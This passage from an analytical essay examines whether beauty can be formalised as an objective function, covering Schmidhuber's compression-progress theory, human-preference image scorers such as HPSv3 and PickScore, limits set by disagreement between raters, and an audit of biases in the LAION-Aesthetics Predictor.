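Phillips and colleagues found that participants preferred either very simple or very complex objects, which produced a U-shaped curve rather than an inverted U. The average may have combined people who prefer simple objects with people who prefer complex ones. If half the viewers score a simple, a medium and a complex object 9, 4 and 1, and the other half score them 1, 4 and 9, the averages are 5, 4 and 5, even though no viewer has a U-shaped preference. Averages can also hide inverted Us when people's preferences peak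 at different levels of complexity.

Neither theory is an objective function until someone specifies how to measure complexity or ease, and for whom. Both then offer a version of the representation claim, but they give less support to the optimisation claim. A system that maximised ease would make everything large, symmetrical and familiar. Berlyne's peak prevents a generator from pushing complexity ever higher, but any pattern with the right amount of complexity gets the maximum score, even if half of it is random noise.

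### Beauty as a short description

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber treats beauty and interest as different quantities, which lets him keep something from both theories. He starts from the idea that an observer stores everything they have perceived and keeps trying to describe it more briefly. The fewer bits the observer needs to encode a new thing, given what they already know, the greater its subjective beauty, though this holds only among things the observer regards as comparable.

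Schmidhuber's main example is faces. Someone who has seen many faces can store a prototype and encode each new face as a set of differences from it. A face close to the prototype takes few bits to encode, so in his theory it looks beautiful. He adds that many people prefer faces like their own because seeing themselves in the mirror every day shifts their prototype.

In 1997 Schmidhuber proposed "low-complexity art", meaning pictures that a very short computer program can draw. One of his drawings, of a butterfly and a vase with a flower, consists entirely of arcs from a simple pattern of circles. He found the design after hundreds of failed attempts. He says that people who understand the construction tend to like the drawing more.

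A beautiful thing can still be boring. Schmidhuber defines its interest as the rate at which it is becoming more beautiful to the observer, or in other words how fast they are learning to compress it. For a learning machine, he turns this into a reward:

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

Here C is the number of bits needed to encode everything observed so far. Suppose a listener's history, including a song they have just heard, takes 1,000 bits. The listener then notices that the chorus is the verse played backwards, and the same history now takes 940 bits, so the reward is 60. Further listening might shorten the encoding to 920 bits and then 918, for rewards of 20 and 2, and by then the song has become dull.

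Both compressors must encode the same history, including the song. If the song accounts for 200 of the 1,000 bits, the history took only 800 bits before the song began. Comparing 940 with 800 would give a reward of −140, which would penalise the listener for hearing anything new. The 60-bit saving can come from any part of the history. For example, 45 bits might come from the song and 15 from older songs that use the same trick.

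Random noise earns no reward because studying it doesn't shorten its description. If the history is 1,000 bits of random static, it still takes 1,000 bits to describe however long the observer studies it. A blank screen also earns no reward once the observer has learned that it is blank, because further watching leaves its description at the same length, which might be 20 bits. Schmidhuber learned from his own early systems how important it is not to reward noise. In 1990 he rewarded a program for its prediction errors, but this draws a system towards noise, which it can never predict. His 1991 version rewarded improvement in its predictions instead.

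In this theory, beauty resembles fluency and interest follows a curve like Berlyne's. Someone who has just heard a song ten times has nothing more to learn from it, and they cannot quickly learn anything from a song in a wholly unfamiliar idiom, so the best choice is somewhere in between. Interest peaks wherever that person is learning fastest, so Schmidhuber does not need to postulate an ideal level of complexity. He uses this to explain why Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music has fewer admirers than pop and why those admirers tend to have studied it.

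Using the theory as an objective function requires choosing a compressor. No general method can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so any practical system has to use an imperfect compressor, and different compressors give different scores. The digits of π look random if a program only counts how often each digit occurs, but a short program can generate them all. One of Schmidhuber's formulas also penalises computing time by one bit for each doubling of the running time. A new compressor that saved 60 bits but took 1,024 times as long (ten doublings) would earn a reward of only 50.

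To predict a particular person's taste, the compressor would have to resemble that person's mind, including everything they have seen and heard, which is a difficulty for the learning claim. Ratings could help fit such a model, but its predictions would go out of date as the person learned. As a version of the representation claim, the theory is more flexible than Birkhoff's because its scores vary with the observer and over time.

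The evidence for Schmidhuber's theory is thin. He cites a 2005 study in which a related measure, how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, predicted where people look better than some earlier methods did, but people often look at things they don't like. He also proposed a good direct test, in which participants learn to predict a sequence and report how rewarding it feels. If the feeling is not strongest when their predictions are improving fastest, the result would count against his theory.

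### Three hard cases

In a list of 10,000 parcel numbers, the last digit of each might be a check digit calculated from the others. A reader who works out the rule no longer has to store the check digits, which take about 3.3 bits each. This saves about 33,000 bits, less a little for storing the rule, compared with 60 bits for the song above. By Schmidhuber's measure, the list is hundreds of times more interesting than the song, at least until the reader has learned the rule.

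Schmidhuber could accept part of this. He thinks that science, jokes and art all draw on the same reward, and working out the rule might well be satisfying. But a theory that treats them alike doesn't distinguish aesthetic pleasure from the pleasure of solving a puzzle. This matters most for the optimisation claim. Rewarding compression progress rules out noise and blank screens, but a generator could still earn very high rewards by hiding easy rules in long lists.

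Minimalist paintings cause a different problem. Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square* (1915) is a black shape on a white ground. If it were an exact square, it would have Birkhoff's maximum score of 1.5, the same as a plain square tile. But the shape is slightly irregular, so strictly it has no symmetry. V and R fall to 0, F rises to 2, HV is at most 1, and the painting scores no more than 0. An irregularity that many visitors would not notice moves it from the top of the scale to near the bottom.

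The other theories do not do much better. By the fluency theory, the painting is appealing because it is easy to take in, but the tile is equally easy. By Schmidhuber's, the painting should become boring within seconds because its description is so short. He does have an ingenious defence, because the reward can come from compressing anything in the viewer's history. Seeing the *Black Square* might change how a viewer understands hundreds of other pictures, which would make the saving large. Something like this probably happens to people who care about modern art. But nobody can count the bits saved, so this defence does not give the painting a score.

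The last case is Francisco Goya's *The Third of May 1808* (1814), whose force lies in its subject. A firing squad is about to shoot a man in a white shirt, who has flung his arms wide. If a copy replaced the rifles with brooms of the same size and at the same angle, the balance, outlines and number of lines would be almost the same, but the picture would be absurd. A formula that measures only shape must score the two pictures almost equally. A compressor with information about firing squads would encode them differently, but the number of bits it uses has no obvious connection with how horrifying a picture is.

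Birkhoff and Schmidhuber both anticipated this problem and limited their theories accordingly. Birkhoff left out what he called connotative associations, such as an object's usefulness. Schmidhuber set aside pleasures that come from outside the learning process, such as a song's association with a first kiss. They could say that horror at an execution is a moral response and that their theories cover only aesthetic ones. That division works for some paintings, but in Goya's, the lantern light falls on the white shirt so that the viewer looks first at the man who is about to die, and it is hard to say what would be good about that arrangement without the execution. With these exclusions, neither theory supports the adequacy claim.

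## Scoring models trained on human ratings and choices

Birkhoff and Schmidhuber decided in advance what makes something beautiful. Developers of trained scoring models collect people's ratings or choices instead, and adjust a neural network until its scores match them. They can then compare the scores with votes that they kept out of the training, which tests the learning claim directly. The work usually has four steps:

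1. Collect judgements. People rate single pictures on a scale, or choose between pictures that a generator made from the same prompt.
2. Encode each picture, and its prompt if it has one, as a long list of numbers. Developers normally reuse a network that already recognises objects or matches pictures with captions.
3. Fit a function that turns the list into a score, by minimising a loss on the collected judgements.
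4. Test the score on new judgements, usually by counting how often the picture that people chose gets the higher score.

The encoding is the main advance on Birkhoff's method. A network that recognises objects encodes a rifle and a broom differently, so a score based on those codes can at least distinguish Goya's firing squad from the copy with brooms. Researchers don't have to list the relevant properties by hand, but they can't easily see which properties the score depends on.

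### Ratings of photographs

Much of the early work relied on AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), a dataset that Naila Murray and colleagues published in 2012. It contains about 250,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter themed contests and members rate the entries from 1 to 10. A typical photograph has around 200 votes. Many early models only sorted the photographs into good and bad, according to whether the average vote was above 5, so a picture averaging 5.1 counted the same as one averaging 8.

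NIMA (Neural Image Assessment), which Hossein Talebi and Peyman Milanfar of Google introduced in 2017, predicts the share of voters who will give a photograph each rating from 1 to 10. An average would lose some of this information. If half the voters give a photograph 1 and half give it 10, it averages 5.5, as does a photograph whose votes divide evenly between 5 and 6.

NIMA's loss compares running totals. Let F(k) be the share of voters who gave a rating of k or lower, and F̂(k) the share that the model predicted. The loss, with the sum running over the ten ratings, is:

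loss = √( (1/10) · Σ (F(k) − F̂(k))² )

Suppose everyone rates a photograph 5. If the model predicts that everyone will rate it 6, the running totals differ only at k = 5, and the loss is √0.1, or about 0.32. If it predicts that everyone will rate it 9, the totals differ at k = 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the loss is √0.4, or about 0.63. An ordinary classification loss would be the same for both predictions, because it ignores the order of the ratings.

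People usually rank photographs by the average of NIMA's predicted votes, which discards the information about disagreement. The predicted spread is still useful for telling whether a photograph is divisive or merely average.

### Choices between generated images

Ratings are hard to pool because one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5. A choice between two pictures avoids this problem. It also suits image generators, which can produce several pictures for one prompt at almost no cost. From 2023, developers therefore trained most of their scorers on choices. Ma, Shui and colleagues list the main datasets:

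| Dataset | Year | Choices | Who chose | Scorer trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv1 | 2023 | 25,000 | Users | HPS |
| ImageRewardDB | 2023 | 137,000 | Annotators | ImageReward |
| Pick-a-Pic | 2023 | 584,000 | Users | PickScore |
| HPDv2 | 2023 | 798,000 | Annotators | HPSv2 |
| HPDv3 | 2025 | 1,170,000 | Annotators and Midjourney users | HPSv3 |

The losses are closely related to the Bradley–Terry loss. For HPS (Human Preference Score), users picked one image from a set of up to four. The loss is −ln P, where P is the exponential of the chosen image's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in the set. If four images score 2, 1, 1 and 0 and the user picks the first, P is 7.39/13.83, or 53%, and the loss is 0.63. With only two images, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss. For ImageReward, annotators ranked several images for each prompt. The developers split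 each ranking into pairs and minimised the Bradley–Terry loss over them.

Pick-a-Pic's users could also declare a tie, so PickScore needs a loss that allows for one:

loss = p_A · ln(p_A / P_A) + p_B · ln(p_B / P_B)

P_A and P_B are the model's predicted probabilities that the user picks image A or image B. The targets p_A and p_B are 1 and 0 if the user picked A, and both 0.5 for a tie. After a clear pick, the formula reduces to −ln P as before. After a tie, the loss is zero if the two scores are equal and 0.43 if they differ by 2, so training on ties moves the two scores closer together.

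PickScore, HPS and HPSv2 use CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into separate lists of numbers, and the score measures how similar the lists are. ImageReward uses BLIP, a related network that combines picture and text. HPSv3 uses a much larger vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, and adds a small network that turns the model's output into a score.

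For each picture, this small network outputs the average μ and spread σ of the bell curve that HPSv3 uses as a score. The predicted chance that people choose the first picture is the Bradley–Terry chance averaged over both bell curves:

P = ∬ [1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))] · N(r₁; μ₁, σ₁) · N(r₂; μ₂, σ₂) dr₁ dr₂

If two pictures' average scores differ by 2 and the spreads are tiny, the model gives the higher-scoring picture an 88% chance of being chosen. If each spread is 2, the chance falls to about 73%. An annotator who then picks the lower-scoring picture adds a loss of about 1.3 instead of 2.1, so a careless click has less effect on training. However, a large spread also reduces the effect of unusual choices that annotators meant.

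### Judges that answer questions

Other recent scorers use a vision-language model's answers to questions. VQAScore is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. UnifiedReward, trained on human preferences, generates a whole-number rating. Neither gives separate reasons for a high or low score, which a checklist can supply.

*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes code for infographics, along with a checklist for judging the results. A language model drafts each checklist from the infographic's brief, averaging about 36 yes-or-no questions. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the finished image. It must point to evidence for every answer, and "unclear" counts as a failure. The questions cover content, layout and style, and the final score is the average of the three pass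 rates.

One brief was for an infographic about health insurance policy. Its checklist has 5 content questions, 16 layout questions and 12 style questions. One content question is whether every digit of "98.2%" is fully visible, and one layout question is whether any of the three numbered policies overlap. Failing a content question deducts 6.7 points out of 100, a layout question 2.1 and a style question 2.8. A clipped digit loses more than twice as many points as a poor choice of colours simply because the checklist has fewer questions about content than about style, so these weights are as arbitrary as some of Birkhoff's.

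Annotators ranked pairs of infographics for 50 development briefs, and the developers revised the checklist's questions until its rankings matched the annotators' more than 90% of the time. They then froze the procedure and applied it to new briefs.

Many of the answers are easy to check. Gao and colleagues asked three people to answer each of 150 sampled checklist questions. Where there was a clear majority answer, it matched the automatic judge's 93.3% of the time. But some of the style questions require an overall aesthetic judgement, such as whether the colours are so good that a designer taking over would change nothing. A vision-language model needs some learned sense of good colour to answer this, so for such questions the checklist still depends on a trained scorer, though one with a narrower task.

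### How often the scores match people's choices

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers on the held-out part of ImageRewardDB, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Scorer | Accuracy on ImageRewardDB |
|---|---|
| VQAScore (no training on preferences) | 56.8% |
| CLIP (no training on preferences) | 57.1% |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% |
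| PickScore | 61.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% |
| Su and colleagues' model | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% |

They also tested three models on 500 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, which none of them had trained on. Their model got 63.6%, a version without its extra training data got 63.2%, and ImageReward got 60.9%. With only 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of which model is best.

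These results are better than they look, because people often disagree with each other. ImageReward reports that two annotators agreed on about 65% of comparisons. If each test label records one annotator's choice, no scorer can get close to 100%, because another annotator would often have chosen the other picture.

Agreement of 65% between people puts the ceiling for a scorer somewhere between 65% and about 77%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose that in every pair a share q of people prefer the more popular picture. Two people chosen at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 65% when q is about 77%. A scorer that always picks the more popular picture matches a random person with probability q, so the ceiling is also about 77%. The ceiling is 65% if people are unanimous on 30% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, because the best possible scorer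 would be right on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others. HPSv3's 66.8% may therefore be close to the ceiling or about ten points below it.

PickScore's developers reported that human experts predicted Pick-a-Pic users' choices about 68% of the time and PickScore about 70%. Su and colleagues used a different selection of pairs, but the comparison suggests that 63.6% leaves some room for improvement. The PickScore result also shows that a scorer can predict a stranger's choices slightly better than an expert can. This doesn't necessarily mean the scorer has better taste, since an expert may choose the picture they think is better, while the scorer only has to learn which one users tend to click.

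Accuracy also depends on how many people's votes make up each test label. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a scorer that chooses A matches a single annotator 60% of the time, the majority of nine annotators 73% of the time, and the majority of nineteen 81% of the time. This helps explain how HPSv3 scores 85.4% on HPDv2, even though annotators' average agreement on that dataset was only 59.9%. On HPDv3, where 9 to 19 people judged most pairs, average agreement was 76.5% and HPSv3 scores 76.9%. The difference between these scores and the mid-60s on ImageRewardDB therefore doesn't show that the scorer is better at scoring one kind of picture.

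A scorer with high agreement may also have become worse at checking what a picture shows. Su and colleagues gave scorers one picture with two captions, only one of which was correct. On Winoground, a test where the captions use the same words in a different order, HPSv3 chose correctly 66.9% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the vision-language model it was built from. Preference training had therefore made the model worse at this task, even though it improved the model's predictions of human choices.

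Su and colleagues blame the training pairs, because when two images differ in both style and accuracy, a model can often predict the choice from style alone. They added about 37,000 pairs to the preference data, each with one picture and two captions. Any part of the score that depends only on the picture is the same for both captions and cancels out of the loss, so the model can improve on these pairs only by comparing the picture with the captions. Average accuracy on their visual tests rose from 78.4% to 85.3%, but accuracy on ImageRewardDB stayed at 66.3%. If annotators' choices had depended heavily on details of the prompt, the improved model should have predicted them better. Annotators may have chosen mostly by appearance, or both versions of the model may already have been near the highest accuracy possible on that dataset.

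*AesCode*'s figure of 80.66% is for a narrower task. Gao and colleagues took five infographics for each of 80 briefs, giving ten pairs per brief, and asked three people to judge each pair. A choice of the higher-scoring infographic counted as 1 and a tie as a half. The participants did not see the briefs, so they could judge how good an infographic looked but not whether it omitted something the client had asked for.

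Agreement rose with the gap between the two scores, from 66.72% when they were less than 5 points apart on the 100-point scale to 80.00% for gaps of 5 to 15 points and 93.76% for larger ones. The overall figure therefore depends on how many pairs in the sample have large gaps. On close pairs, the checklist does about as well as the image scorers do on ImageRewardDB.

The result also implies that people often agree about infographics. By the formula above, ignoring ties, a scorer can match 80.66% of individual choices only if two randomly chosen people agree on at least 69% of the pairs. For the pairs with large gaps, they must agree on at least 88%. This is plausible, since nearly everybody dislikes overlapping text and clipped charts.

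### Liking as a weighted sum

Psychologists have tried to predict liking with models simple enough to inspect. In *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration* (2020, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021), Iigaya, Yi and colleagues asked people to rate how much they liked paintings on a four-point scale. Seven people in the laboratory each rated 1,001 paintings, and 1,359 people online rated about 60 each. The paintings included impressionist, cubist, abstract and colour-field works.

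The researchers described every painting with the same 13 features. Software calculated nine of them, such as contrast in hue and the size of the largest region. The other four were how concrete the painting is, how dynamic, how warm and how positive in mood. Thirteen people with experience of art rated these, and the model used their averages. The predicted liking is a weighted sum:

liking = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₃f₁₃

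Each viewer has their own weights for a painting's features. As an invented example with one feature, suppose concreteness runs from −1 to 1 and two viewers each have a baseline of 1.5. A landscape with concreteness 0.8 gets 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.98 from a viewer whose weight is 0.6, and 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.10 from a viewer whose weight is −0.5. The same features can therefore represent opposite tastes. They can also represent a liking for gloomy pictures, and the researchers mention *The Scream* as a painting with a negative mood that people may still value highly.

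The model predicted ratings of new paintings better than chance for all seven laboratory participants. It did so even when its weights came from the other six participants or from the online group, which is evidence that many people share some of the pattern. Weights fitted to each online participant formed three clusters. About 78% of them preferred concrete scenes, 15% preferred abstract and colour-field paintings, and 7% preferred dynamic works such as cubist ones.

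A further test used 716 photographs from AVA, with new ratings from 382 people. Weights learned from photographs predicted liking for paintings, and weights learned from paintings predicted liking for photographs less well. Both did better than chance, but that is a low standard. The scale on the study's chart of these correlations stops at 0.4, which suggests that the model explained at most about 16% of the variation in ratings. This version used only the features that software can calculate, and the version for paintings did somewhat better with all 13.

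In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (2023), Iigaya, Yi and colleagues repeated the rating task in a brain scanner. Six people each rated 1,000 paintings over four days, seeing each for three seconds. The weighted sum of features again predicted every participant's ratings better than chance. Simple features such as hue correlated with activity in early visual areas, abstract features such as concreteness with activity in later areas, and liking with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. These correlations fit the idea that the brain adds up features but do not show that it does.

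The 2023 study also bears on whether a good picture is more than the sum of its parts. The researchers added products of features to the model, so that the effect of warmth, for example, could depend on how abstract the painting was. This improved the predictions only modestly. But a product of two broad features only crudely captures how a patch of red balances a composition, so the result is weak evidence against Chang's organic unities.

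In Caltech's *How the Brain Creates Your Taste in Art*, Iigaya said that the model "can explain large variations in preferences". In *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, a commentary on the 2021 study, Zhang and Kreiman wrote more cautiously that the features partially explain preference, and their description fits the numbers better.

### The viewer and the moment

An article in The Conversation objects to what appears to be the 2021 study. It argues that nobody can predict how much people will like an object from its characteristics alone, because liking also depends on their experience, their expectations and the situation. It adds that not everybody likes symmetry and that people come to dislike things they once loved.

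The weighted sum can account for differences between people because it allows each viewer to have different weights. Changes within one person are a more serious problem because the model assumes that a viewer's weights stay fixed. The laboratory participants rated each painting only once, so the study could not measure how often people change their minds or show how accurately any model could predict an individual's ratings. If the same person would give a painting 3 on Monday and 1 on Friday, even a perfect model of their usual taste would make large errors.

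*Beauty in abstract paintings* provides direct evidence that circumstances affect aesthetic judgments. It reports a contrast effect, in which the images people have just seen change how beautiful they find the next one. HPSv3 would give that next image the same score whatever came before it, because its only inputs are the image and the prompt. Developers could add the previous images as an input, much as enlarging the state fixed the rewards for playlists, but they would need many more votes for the model to learn the contrast effect.

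John O'Doherty, who led the laboratory behind both studies, accepts much of this. He said in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* that the model had not explained the parts of taste unique to an individual, which might depend on a painting's meaning or on the viewer's past. He thought a model might still learn them, but only from a detailed study of each person, and the results might not apply to anyone else.

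### Which kinds of work

Preferences learned from one kind of object don't always apply to another. In *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences*, participants preferred more saturated colour in faces but not in fractal art or snacks, and showed a hue preference only in fractals. A scoring model therefore has to identify the kind of object before it can weight colour correctly, which may be one advantage of large networks over a fixed list of features.

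Ratings of art are also harder to predict than ratings of ordinary scenes. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* used visual features to predict how beautiful viewers found two films from moment to moment. Models trained on some viewers' ratings predicted those of other viewers, and models trained on one film predicted ratings of the other. Prediction across viewers was weaker for *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of Van Gogh's paintings, than for the documentary *Home*.

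The evidence that aesthetic preferences can be learned is therefore strongest for a group's choices between generated images or infographics when one of the pair is clearly better. When the two are close, scoring models pick the preferred one about two-thirds of the time, and disagreement between people probably explains much of the remaining error. For paintings, the evidence shows only that models can partly predict how much people like them, and there is hardly any evidence that models can predict one person's taste over time. A scoring model must also work on new works, and HPSv2's lower accuracy on newer images suggests that developers will have to keep collecting votes as styles change.

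## Whose taste a learned score represents

HPSv3 gives a picture the same score for every viewer. A single score works well only if people mostly agree, and average ratings make it easy to overestimate how much they do. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, researchers randomly split the people who had rated a set of images for beauty into halves. The average ratings of the two halves had a correlation of 0.976, but the ratings of two individuals had a typical correlation of only about 0.40.

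Average ratings are stable because individual differences cancel out. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, calculated that when 80 judges' ratings correlate with each other at only 0.10, their averages still have a reliability of 0.90. Psychologists had taken such high reliabilities as evidence that people agree about which faces are attractive.

### Shared and private taste

The same person's ratings change from week to week, so a low correlation between two people's ratings doesn't prove that their tastes differ. Hönekopp therefore asked people to rate photographs of faces twice, a week apart, and divided the variation in their ratings into shared taste, private taste and error. Shared taste is the variation between the faces' average ratings. Private taste is the variation from individual judges departing from those averages in the same way both times, and departures that don't recur count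 as error.

Suppose three faces have average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and one judge rates them 3, 4 and 7 in each of two weeks. The extra two points for the last face are private taste. If the judge gave that face 7 in the first week and 3 in the second, the difference between the two ratings would be error.

Hönekopp's "beholder index" is private taste's share of the stable variation:

beholder index = V_private / (V_private + V_shared)

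In the first experiment, with 77 faces, private taste had a variance of 0.694 and shared taste 0.721, so the index was 0.49. It was 0.56 in an experiment with faces and judges from several ethnic groups, and 0.44 in one with 100 students. Private and shared taste mattered about equally. These figures exclude differences between judges who rate every face lower and those who rate every face higher. Counting those differences as private taste raises the index to between 0.57 and 0.65.

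The index also depends on which faces people see. It averaged 0.84 for the half of the faces with middling average ratings and 0.35 for the other half, which contained the most and least attractive faces. The amount of private taste was nearly the same in both halves, but average ratings differed much less among the middling faces. Private taste should likewise matter most for generated images when two pictures are about equally popular.

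*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied Hönekopp's method to ratings by 95 women of 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. Among the women who rated by their own taste, the index was 0.36 for the faces and 0.74 for the paintings.

These figures limit how well any single score can match individual taste. Even a score equal to each picture's true average rating would have a correlation of only √(1 − index) with one person's stable taste. If ratings follow bell curves, that score would rank a pair of pictures as the person would with probability ½ + arcsin(correlation)/π.

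| What people rated | Beholder index | Best correlation with one person's taste | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Leder and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.80 | 79% |
| Faces (Hönekopp, first experiment) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Abstract paintings (Leder and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.51 | 67% |

The 67% for abstract paintings is close to HPSv3's accuracy on ImageRewardDB. That may be a coincidence, since most generated images aren't abstract. But even a scorer that predicted average taste perfectly could be right only two-thirds of the time.

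Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the women to rate the pictures as they thought people in general would. This lowered the index to 0.27 for faces but only to 0.68 for the paintings, presumably because the paintings have less of a common standard to guess. Developers therefore can't expect to get a common taste in abstract art by telling annotators to set their own aside.

Abstract paintings may be an extreme case, but taste in art seems to vary more from person to person than taste in faces. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues found high agreement about faces and natural landscapes and low agreement about architecture and artworks, although each person's own preferences were about equally consistent in every category (*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, 2018). Chamberlain puts agreement between observers at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12%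 for architecture and 8% for art (*The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, 2022).

*Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) reports that faces again ranked first and landscapes second when participants had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen. Vessel suggested that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgements of them have more consequences in daily life. The institute overstated the result when it added that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite, because agreement of 8% suggests that tastes are nearly unrelated rather than opposed. The division between nature and culture has exceptions, since *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that people differ greatly in which voices they like.

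### What averaging does

Suppose 60% of viewers rate a fashion photograph 9 and 40% rate it 2. Its average is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, so it ranks below a pleasant, unremarkable picture that everybody rates 6.5.

Choices between the two pictures give the opposite result. The 60% pick the photograph, and the Bradley–Terry model puts it ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But choices don't measure how strongly people feel. If the photograph's admirers rated it only 7, its average would drop to 5.0, yet it would still win the choices by the same margin. Training a scorer on ratings can therefore make it favour bland pictures, while training it on choices makes it follow the majority, however much the minority dislikes the result.

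Krea, which develops image generators, has argued in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) that averaged taste satisfies nobody. It gives the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model trained on either user's choices alone could do that user's style well, but a model trained on both users' choices leans too little towards either style to please anyone. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) lists the typical compromises as simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a collapse in colour grading.

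The argument only works if people find the compromise tolerable. Suppose the 60% who love the fashion photograph would rate a minimalist drawing 2, and the other 40% would rate it 9. The drawing averages 4.8 and the photograph 6.2, so a compromise that everybody rates 6.5 beats both, and nobody gets a picture they would rate 9. But if everybody rated the compromise 5, the photograph would win, and averaging would satisfy the majority completely while giving the minority pictures they dislike.

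Krea's solution was to choose an artistic direction and train towards it. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the resulting model does about as well as leading closed models when people compare their images. If so, a generator can have a distinctive style without losing votes from the general public. But the style still reflects one team's taste, and every user gets it by default.

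### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

One of the most influential scorers reflects the taste of fairly few people. LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for AI research, used its LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to select about 1.2 billion images from 5.86 billion. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on the selected images, and researchers also use the predictor to evaluate generated images. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor's scores and used public documents to reconstruct how it was developed.

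Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher who founded LAION, built the predictor on his own. The predictor encodes a picture with CLIP and passes the resulting numbers through a small network that predicts a rating from 1 to 10. Schuhmann chose the network by looking at its results, and he weighted the three training datasets equally because that worked best according to his "subjective taste".

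| Dataset | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | DPChallenge members | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 LAION volunteers | 1 |

Simulacra Aesthetic Captions is a dataset of AI-generated images, and 50 people supplied 87.4% of its ratings. Its documentation describes the raters as largely Western, and mostly AI developers and enthusiasts who were likely to favour fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

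AVA has far more ratings, but they don't measure exactly how much people like a picture, which is what Schuhmann wanted to predict. DPChallenge members vote on how good a photograph is for its contest's theme, so a 6 in a contest about fear is not equivalent to a 6 in one about skies, and photographs on negative themes tend to get lower votes. Schuhmann trained the predictor on these votes as if they measured only liking. The training also used average votes, although AVA includes the full spread. AVA's creators had found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional.

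Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a threshold that researchers often use for high quality. These were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and four other works. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. None came from the museum's Islamic or Egyptian collections, or from the department that combines African, Oceanian and ancient American art.

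The predictor also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose collection is mostly modern Western art. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both French painters of city streets. Only 1 of 762 works by Pablo Picasso reached 6.5, and none of the 479 by Salvador Dalí or the 4,968 abstract paintings did.

About 12% of WikiArt's cityscapes scored at least 6.5, compared with 5% of portraits and 4% of landscapes. Cortès and Blanchard may account for most of this apparent preference for cities. If WikiArt classes all their works as cityscapes, only about 4% of other artists' cityscapes scored that high.

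Taylor and colleagues examined the captions in LAION's own selection. Captions that mention women appear more often than chance would predict among images scoring 6.5 or more, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ people appear less often.

Taylor and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of realist, imperial and male gazes. The realist interpretation has the most direct support, since the predictor gives low scores to cubist, surrealist and abstract work even within Western art.

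The imperial interpretation is less certain because the museum's departments differ in medium as well as culture. None of the 7,260 images of arms and armour passed, nor did any of the 8,124 from the Costume Institute or the 30,011 of Greek and Roman art. Only 1 of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts did. That department's median score was 4.72, almost identical to the 4.71 for African, Oceanian and ancient American art, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median, at 4.29. A preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects would produce much of this pattern, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge. Comparing Persian miniatures with European watercolours would be a better test of cultural bias. Whatever the cause, a developer who filters training images at 6.5 would still lose the Egyptian collection.

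The caption counts show that the predictor favours pictures whose captions mention women, but a male gaze depends on how the pictures portray women, which the counts don't measure. Taylor and colleagues connect the result to Schuhmann's taste. He made the design decisions, but contest voters rated about 60% of the training images. Retraining the network on each dataset separately would show where the preference comes from.

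Taylor and colleagues recommend descriptive measures rather than a better universal scorer, and say that the predictor is more accurately described as a measure of photorealism. Describing it this way would at least stop people from mistaking a style for quality, although the 60 Japanese woodblock prints fit the description badly.

### How HPSv3's developers filtered disagreement

Ma, Shui and colleagues selected both annotators and image pairs for agreement when they developed HPSv3. They had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs and reported a convergence of 80%. To qualify, an annotator then had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone who agrees with the accepted answers 80% of the time would have a 63% chance of passing, compared with 5% for someone who agrees 60% of the time.

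The developers kept only the pairs on which these annotators clearly agreed. The choices from Midjourney users did not go through this procedure. Guo and colleagues note that about 89% of the annotators were aged between 18 and 40, and argue that the filtering discards disagreement, which is where unconventional preferences would appear.

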